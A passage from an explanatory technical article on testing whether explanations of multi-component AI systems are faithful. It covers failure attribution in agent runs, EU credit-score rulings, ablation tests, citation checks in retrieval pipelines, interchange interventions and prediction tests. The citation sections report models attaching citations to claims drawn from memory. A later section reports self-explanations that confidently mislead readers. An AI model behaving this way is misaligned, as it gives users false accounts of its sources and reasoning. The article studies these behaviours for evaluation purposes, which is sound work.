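The lookup appears to matter as much as the decision, because rerunning from the lookup also lets the agent decide again. Shah therefore looks for the latest step from which rerunning still makes a statistically clear difference. In this case that step is the decision, because the agent has already committed to its choice by the next step.

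This rule selects the last step at which the failure could still be avoided, which may not be the best place to prevent it. If a faulty lookup made the wrong decision 90 percent likely, rerunning the decision would still avoid the failure in one run in ten. With enough reruns, the rule would select the decision, although repairing the lookup might prevent far more failures. The selected step can also depend on the number of reruns, because a small effect at a later step becomes statistically clear only with more data.

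For failures that need two bad steps, Shah uses the Shapley value. In a simulated example, each of two steps goes wrong 30 percent of the time when rerun, and the run fails only if both do. Rerunning both steps lowers the failure rate from 100 to 9 percent, and splitting that reduction of 0.91 equally gives each step 0.455. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. Shah tested the method's accuracy only on simulations like this, where the right answer is known. The demonstrations use imitation tools without real side effects.

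A failed task can succeed by chance when it is rerun, so success after a step is repaired does not by itself show that the repair helped. *MASIF* (2026) tested for this by rerunning failed tasks from the same point with a suspect step either repaired or left unchanged. In one of seven configurations, 42.1 percent of the failed runs succeeded with the step unchanged, and the repair added no clear benefit. The repair did add a substantial benefit in four other configurations.

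A repair that works better than chance may still not identify the original fault. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by how much acting on it improves the success rate, and notes that an effective intervention need not be at the earliest cause. In the captioning system, for example, the reranker can make up for the detector's mistake by choosing a better caption.

### How accurately models find the failing step

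Reruns are expensive, so many developers ask a language model to read the record of a failed run and name the agent and step responsible. Studies of how well this works usually start from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. According to Chaughule and colleagues, the highest accuracy in the original study was 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for naming the step.

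Later results are better but still poor. *DeFA* (2026) tested a standard method, which processes the record one step at a time, on all 184 Who&When failures. In three sets of results, the method identified the right agent in 41 to 47 percent of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27 percent. Its chosen step was within three steps of the correct one about 60 percent of the time. *AgenTracer* reports that models trained for this task can outperform much larger general-purpose ones, though the large models it tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current.

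Finding the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step, because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent. Knowing only the agent may be enough to decide which team should investigate, but not what to fix.

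Low scores might also reflect doubtful answers in the benchmark. People often disagree about where a run went wrong.

| Study | Agreement between people |
|---|---|
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) | 0.72 on the agent, 0.64 on the step |
| *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) | 0.91 on the step in customer-service tasks, 0.67 in long coding tasks |
| *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) | All three people marked 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked |

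The first two studies use different scales, but on both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the third, 56.1 percent of the steps had been marked by only one person. Some of these people were presumably mistaken. Others may have been right about different steps, since a run with two faults, like the loan refusal with two wrong records, has no single correct answer.

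*Who&When Pro* does not rely on people's judgement. Its developers took successful runs, inserted an error into each at a known step and let them continue. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, they kept only the runs where the error turned success into failure, which left 12,326 failures with a known cause. But this procedure favours failures with one decisive error, so it is a poor way to collect cases where either of two faults would have been enough to cause the failure.

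Inserted errors may also be too easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each benchmark it examined, a predictor that never compared steps could match or beat GPT-4.1. On a benchmark that mixes inserted and natural failures, a classifier reading one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall because it did better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method can diagnose failures in a working product.

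Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, have a language model check each run against a list of requirements, such as choosing the right tool and keeping track of the current state. Failures to keep track of the state were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. A developer can use such a check to see which requirement a run broke, but only a rerun can show whether meeting it would have changed the outcome.

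It may be best to leave some failures unassigned. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that learns from the mistakes of customer-service agents. Where possible, it replays a failure while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If this doesn't isolate a cause, the system records "multi-cause or unknown", because training the model on a failure caused by a broken tool could teach it to work around the tool.

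### When the law treats a score as the decision

European courts have had to decide a similar question about credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. If one company calculates a score and another uses it to refuse a loan, it is not obvious which of them made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because any harm came from the lender's independent choice. The Court disagreed. The National Law Review reports that a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's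 *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, an applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from the agency, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give her one.

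The Court's test concerns how the lender generally uses the score, so its result can differ from that of a test of one case. In the lending example, a bureau output of 0 always leads to refusal, so it would very probably count as a decision. The same is true for the applicant with two wrong records, even though the bank would have refused that applicant whatever the bureau's output. The score might not count if another lender treated it as one minor factor among many.

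In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court addressed what the company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The word "actually" makes this close to a requirement of faithfulness. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights.

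The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For the applicant with two wrong records, whether this is enough depends on which result and which data the explanation covers. The bureau could truthfully tell her that a clean payment record would have changed its output from 0 to 1. She could then spend weeks getting the record corrected, apply again, and be refused again because of her income.

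## Testing whether an explanation matches the system

Running the bureau's model on a corrected payment record would confirm what the bureau told the applicant who had two wrong records. But only running the whole lending system would show that this correction doesn't get her a loan.

A test is useful only if it can detect the kind of mistake that matters. Output fidelity compares outputs, so it can't detect a false account of the steps that produced them, though other tests can detect more kinds of mistakes.

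| Test | What the tester does | What the test can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Input ablation | Replaces the inputs that an explanation ranks highest | Inputs that make little difference to the output |
| Citation test | Removes or edits a passage that an answer cites | Sources that the answer did not depend on |
| Interchange intervention | Moves a component's output from one run into another | False claims about the steps between components |
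| Known-answer pipeline | Explains a system whose workings the tester already knows | Faults in the method that produces the explanations |
| Prediction test | Asks readers to predict outputs for changed inputs | Explanations that leave readers no better informed |

### Removing important inputs

Chen and colleagues used input ablation on their pipelines, a test that replaces the top-ranked inputs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen inputs gives a comparison. If replacing the top-ranked inputs changes the output no more than replacing the random ones, the ranking is probably wrong.

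A model built to take 22 inputs can't run on 17, so a tester who removes inputs has to decide how to handle the missing ones. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes three common choices: a neutral value such as zero, an average over many possible values, or a separate model trained without the input. It also shows that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, work by simulating the removal of inputs. An ablation test can therefore favour an explanation method that handles missing inputs the same way the test does.

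Replacing inputs can also create cases that no model was trained on. Suppose a tester replaces an applicant's age with the average, 45, but leaves the age of her oldest account at 50 years. The model may give this impossible person a strange score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that it is then hard to tell whether the output changed because the input was important or because the altered case was unusual. The same problem can occur between components, for example if a tester sends the bank a credit score of 0 when real scores never fall below 300.

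Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester removes the top-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on examples with gaps, the gaps in the test examples are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy falls much further than it does when inputs are removed at random, the top-ranked inputs contained useful information.

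If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is ambiguous, because another input may carry the same information. Suppose a lender's model uses income, and the data also include a tax figure that always matches it. An explanation that ranks income first is correct, but a model retrained without income can use the tax figure and do just as well. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) addresses this with a recursive version of the test, which ranks the remaining inputs again after each round of removal and retraining.

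The gaps can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation of bird photographs always removes a bird-shaped patch, the new model can learn to identify birds from the shape of the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reports that later researchers named this problem "class information leakage" and designed replacements for ROAR, including ROAD and Eval-X. ROAD fills each gap with values estimated from nearby pixels, which makes the hole harder to detect. Eval-X trains a model on examples with random parts missing.

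In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still described ROAR as one of the more defensible tests, though the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments. The paper also described the opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks whether a new model can learn the task from them.

Retraining has a more basic drawback for a deployed system, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, because the tester no longer measures the model that the explanation describes. ROAR tests whether the top-ranked inputs contain useful information, but a bank's customers want to know whether the bank's model used those inputs. It is usually better to leave the models unchanged and replace inputs with values from real, similar cases.

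Changing inputs can't distinguish two accounts that give the same output for every input, however carefully the tester chooses the replacements. For the lending system, a rival account in which some component first combines p and i will pass every ablation test that the true account passes.

### Checking whether an answer used its citations

In many question-answering products, one component retrieves passages and a language model then writes an answer that cites them. Each citation is a local explanation of where a statement came from.

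In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped to cause the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany might write "Berlin" from memory and then look for a passage that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. A reader who checks the passage will find that it supports the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) says that nobody has verified the critical assumption that cited documents causally influence what the model writes.

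One can test whether a cited passage affected the answer by removing it and asking the question again. If the answer changes, the passage probably mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used memorized information or found the same fact in another passage.

Editing the fact is more informative than deleting the passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and its memory if it repeated the original.

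The test covered five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and one Llama 3.1 model, with 800 questions each. Among the claims the test could classify, the share that came from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3 percent for the largest, and was 15.7 percent for Llama. The four models with at least three billion parameters attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

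These rates depend partly on how far the false date is from the true one. The largest Qwen model answered from memory 8.5 percent of the time when the dates were two to five years apart, and 17.6 percent of the time when they were more than a century apart. A model may answer from memory when a passage gives an absurd date but use the same passage when the date is plausible. The largest Qwen model also detected many of the edits. In about a quarter of its records, it gave the false value but included the value from memory and a warning that the source seemed wrong.

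Such a test can easily go wrong. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers changed dates in the text of the passages but not in their titles, so a passage edited to read "2029" could still have the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". A model that took 2016 from the heading appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues then used the results to judge other tests. One test deleted one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the model's claim became. It separated remembered claims from the rest with an ROC AUC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers suggest deletion works poorly because it removes support for every possible answer at once, while an edit makes the model choose between two.

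The standard way to check citations is to have another model judge whether the cited passages support the claim. This check did no better than guessing for any of the six models. Abbas and colleagues call the cause structural, because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary use, but some of the failure they found came from the checker itself. After the edit, none of the passages that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cited for remembered claims contained the claimed number, and the checker still didn't detect the mismatch.

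The study covers only claims that contain numbers, and its models are small and no longer current. Its method should still work on larger models, since a tester only has to edit the passages and read the answers.

### Planting words to attract a citation

Wallat and colleagues tested the citation instead of the claim. They took a few words from a model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to a passage that the model had not cited for that statement. If the citation then moved to the altered passage, the model was probably matching words. With Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, this happened in 12 percent of cases when the words were added to a random passage, 57 percent when they were added to a relevant passage that the model had not cited at all, and 55 percent when they were added to a passage already cited for something else.

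These figures lacked a control. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and also measured how often the model cited the same passages without the added words. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, that rate was 100 percent, because the researchers had selected passages the model cited. With the added words, the rate was 79 to 90 percent, which would look alarming without the control.

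The control makes no difference for relevant passages that the model had not cited, because by definition its original answer never cites them. Adding the words led the model to cite these passages for 9 to 15 percent of claims in three question sets based on Wikipedia and for 3 percent in one based on other web pages. The missing control therefore can't explain why Wallat and colleagues found 57 percent. The two studies used different models and citation formats, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared.

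In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. The researchers added four words from its answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model cited that summary instead. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained the words of the claim.

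They also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web questions. One would expect this if training rewards only the answer, not the citation.

### Moving a component's output between runs

To test claims about steps, the tester has to intervene between the components. Geiger and colleagues developed a theory for this, set out in general form in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The theory treats both the system and its explanation as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for how each one depends on others. The explanation is a faithful abstraction if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the system.

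The main test is the interchange intervention, which has four steps:

1. Choose a step in the explanation and the component output that is supposed to match it.
2. Run the system on one input, called the source, and save that component's output.
3. Run the system on a second input, called the base, but insert the saved output in place of the component's own.
4. Make the same swap in the explanation, and compare its prediction with the system's output.

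In the rival account of the lending system, the first component combines the payment record with income, and the second adds credit history.

The source is an applicant with a long history, no missed payments and insufficient income (1, 1, 0). The base is an applicant with a long history, a missed payment and sufficient income (1, 0, 1). The system refuses both.

| | Real system | True account: h and p first | Rival account: p and i first |
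|---|---|---|---|
| First component's output for the source | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Remaining input from the base | i = 1 | i = 1 | h = 1 |
| Decision after the swap | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

The bureau's output for the source is 1. When the tester inserts it into the base run, the bank receives a 1 along with sufficient income and approves the loan. Under the rival account, the bureau's output means "no missed payments and sufficient income". That is false of the source, so the rival account predicts a refusal. The approval refutes this account, which no test on inputs could distinguish from the true one.

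Many other swaps would not have distinguished the two accounts, which give different predictions for only 12 of the 64 ordered pairs of source and base. For example, if the source had met all three conditions, both accounts would have predicted approval.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps where the explanation and the system give the same output. At 100 percent, the explanation is an exact abstraction, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes anything lower as approximate. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy to measure faithfulness.

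A high figure can still be misleading. The rival account gets the order of the steps wrong, yet it is right for 52 of the 64 pairs, or 81 percent. An account that always predicts refusal is right for 56 pairs, or 88 percent, because most swaps end in refusal. As with output fidelity, the figure depends on which cases the tester includes. It is more useful to report the result for the pairs on which the competing accounts disagree, where the rival is wrong on all 12.

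The one-model sentence about three conditions doesn't include a bureau, so it implies no prediction for this test. Testing it as an account of the steps requires a stronger claim, such as "nothing except the applicant's three facts can change the decision". The same swap refutes that claim, because the decision changed even though the base applicant's facts did not.

Similar tests are common in research on single networks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) lists several related methods, including activation patching and causal scrubbing. Activation patching also copies internal values between runs. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace values in ways that should make no difference if their hypothesis is right, then check whether the behaviour stays the same.

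Inside a single network, researchers first have to find where the network represents a quantity, which may be spread over many numbers. This is easier with separately trained components, because researchers already know they can intervene at the connections between them. But a component's output can still carry several kinds of information. For example, a credit score of 700 reflects history, payments and perhaps much else, so copying it from one run into another transfers all of that information together.

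Interchange interventions use values that the system has produced, which avoids impossible scores, but they can still create unusual combinations. In the captioning system, inserting the word list from a beach photograph into a run on a kitchen photograph would make the Caption Reranker compare beach captions with a kitchen. Its behaviour there might reveal little about how it normally works, so the two photographs should be fairly similar.

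The number of tests can also grow quickly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that testing each part separately takes one run per part, but testing every combination of n parts takes 2ⁿ runs. For each pair of inputs, that is four runs for the lending system and 1,024 for a system of ten components. Testing every combination is manageable for most pipelines, but not for the thousands of parts inside a language model.

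### Testing the method on a system with known answers

A tester can also check the explanation method before using it on a real system, by applying it to a system whose workings are known. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR this way, using artificial data in which they knew each input's true importance. They confirmed that ROAR penalised a ranking that put the useless inputs first. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to feature attribution methods.

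For methods that explain several models, the known system should include the features that cause trouble in pipelines. One is an input that earns points but can never change the decision, like the payment record in the earlier example of a bureau that awarded 40 and 20 points. Passing shares back gave that record a third of the credit. Other such features are an input that two components use, two mistakes that cancel out, and a model that handles only 5 percent of cases.

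A tester can also put known faults into a real pipeline. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), studied pipelines that retrieve passages and write answers, and counted a diagnosis as successful only if it identified both of two faults inserted together. Guo also changed the retrieval and writing stages separately for 500 questions. The RAGAS faithfulness score is meant to assess the writing, but it responded about as strongly to changes in retrieval, so someone who saw it fall could easily have blamed the wrong component.

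Guo argues that to diagnose a pipeline, a tester needs at least as many independent measures as the pipeline has stages. If retrieval and writing can each lower a single score by ten points, for example, the tester can't tell from a ten-point drop which one got worse.

Testing a method on a system whose workings are already known can show that the method is faulty, but a method that passes may still fail on a real system, which usually has more components and messier data.

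### Asking readers to predict the system's behaviour

In a prediction test, a reader sees an explanation of one output and predicts the system's output for a changed input. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for starfish too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

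Longer outputs need less exact questions. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, but a reader can predict whether it will mention a particular event. If the output is a number, a tester can ask which way it will change. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) offers three possible answers: the prediction will rise by more than 5 percent, fall by more than 5 percent, or stay within that range.

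A correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped, since the reader might have guessed correctly without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore uses two phases. The reader first predicts the new answer from the original question and answer alone, then predicts it again with the explanation. The difference between the two predictions measures the explanation's contribution.

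Many researchers now use language models as the readers because they are cheaper than people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both in its tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation. A model that knows about starfish may predict the answer from its own knowledge, so a useless explanation would look harmless and a good one could do little to improve the prediction.

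The choice of reader can reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour and tested the explanations on five readers, ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to make confident, specific statements about what would change their behaviour. These statements were often wrong, and they misled strong readers who would have guessed well without them.

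Prediction tests measure whether an explanation helps readers answer the test's questions, not whether it is faithful to the system. They show what readers have learned about the components only if the questions involve changes to those components, as in the comparison proposed earlier for the lending system.

### When explanation methods agree

The true explanation of a real system is usually unknown, so one way to test an explanation is to check whether several methods agree on it. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that such agreement can justify trust, much as scientists often become more confident in a result when several methods, each prone to different errors, all produce it. They accept that all the methods might agree and still be wrong, so they also require each method to first give consistent explanations for related cases.

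An October 2026 study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found that agreement was a poor guide to causal effects. It used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that represents one of the model's layers using a dictionary of 32,768 patterns, called features. The researchers trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features. They used three methods to attribute the probe's output to 116 of the features.

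To measure causal effects, they increased each feature inside the running language model and recorded how its next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful". They compared the methods using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. For a probe made from a small neural network, the three methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but much lower correlations with the measured effects.

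| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the first two figures for size remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The methods therefore gave some information about which features mattered, but the study detected none about whether a feature made the model's output more positive or more negative.

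These attributions were averages over many sentences. In a further test on 100 sentences, the researchers compared the averages with attributions for each sentence, counting only features that were active in it. The sentence's own attributions correlated weakly and positively with the direction of the effects (0.09), while the averages correlated negatively (−0.44). The averages correlated more strongly with the size of the effects (0.37 against 0.08). With a simpler linear probe, averaging again reversed the sign of the correlation for direction, but the difference for size was not statistically clear. Averaging can therefore help find features that matter in general and still misrepresent what they do in a particular case.

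The study is weaker evidence against the attribution methods. The methods explained the probe, but the researchers deliberately measured effects on the language model's choice of words. The two models were trained separately, so an attribution could be perfectly faithful to the probe and have little to do with the language model. The results do show the danger of explaining only one model, because anyone who took an explanation of the probe as an explanation of the language model would often have been wrong, however many methods agreed.

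The study also doesn't refute Schuster and Boge's full proposal, which relies on methods that make different errors. The three methods here are closely related, and for the linear probe they are mathematically identical, so their agreement there was guaranteed. Covert and colleagues showed that many popular methods are similarly related. Agreement between such methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. Disagreement is more informative, because when two methods meant to measure the same quantity against the same baseline disagree, at least one must be wrong.

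The researchers also used pairs of sentences with a known difference. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features that had changed, with an ROC AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, SHAP did little better than guessing, at 0.52, even though the language model's preference moved in the right direction for 77 percent of the deletions. A method's failure to find an important feature is therefore not good evidence that nothing important changed.

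### A procedure for testing an explanation

The following procedure uses the tests above on an explanation of a whole system.

1. **Separate the claims.** Write each claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. State which versions of the components and which range of inputs it covers.
2. **Choose an intervention that could refute each claim.** Write down in advance which result would count against it. If there is a rival account, choose a case for which the two predict different results.
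3. **Run a control.** Repeat each run without the change. If the system's outputs are partly random, one changed decision proves nothing.
4. **Test each component and each route separately.** Then test the whole system, since true statements about the parts can combine into a false one.
5. **Test on different inputs.** Include rare cases, and kinds of cases that may become more common.
6. **Repeat the tests after any update.** Save the inputs and expected results, and rerun them whenever someone changes a component, its instructions or the connections between components.

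For the lending system, the first two steps might produce this list.

| Claim | Intervention | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau requires both a long history and no missed payments. | Run the bureau's model with a short history and no missed payments. | The bureau outputs 1. |
| Sufficient income can't make up for a bureau output of 0. | Set the bureau's output to 0 and income to sufficient. | The bank approves the loan. |
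| The payment record affects the decision only through the bureau's output. | Change the payment record but hold the bureau's output fixed. | The decision changes. |

All three claims pass at first. When the bureau retrains its model to ignore credit history, the first claim fails and the other two still pass, so the bank knows which part of its explanation to correct. A test that only compared decisions for recent applicants might miss the change, because few of them may have a short history, no missed payments and sufficient income.

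### When a component is closed to the tester

Testers often can't inspect every component. The tests they can still do depend on whether they can run the closed component and whether they can change what it sends to the others.

If the bank can buy the bureau's scores but can't see the bureau's model, it can still submit test applicants and record their scores, as long as the contract and the law allow this. It can also insert any score into its own system. This is enough to run the interchange test above, which used only the bureau's outputs, so the bank could refute the rival account without learning how the bureau's model works inside.

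Closed language models allow similar tests. Abbas and colleagues' test with edited facts needs only text, so anyone who supplies the passages can run it. It isn't possible if the product does its own searching and doesn't let users edit the results. They report that the best methods they found for detecting unused citations need the probability of each word with and without the passages, which the leading closed models do not provide.

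If the tester can't run the component, its owner may agree to run the tests. The tester should choose the cases and keep them secret until the owner has committed to a version of the model. Repeating a few cases under different names can show whether the answers are consistent, though it can't prove that the owner used the model that serves customers.

An applicant has the least access, since she sees only the final decision and perhaps her score. To find out which company used her payment record, she would have to ask someone who can see the connections between the components.

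Closed components can also change without notice. A tester who can still run the component should keep a fixed set of cases and submit them regularly, for example once a week. If the answers start to differ from earlier ones by more than normal random variation, the tester should repeat the tests for every claim that depends on that component.
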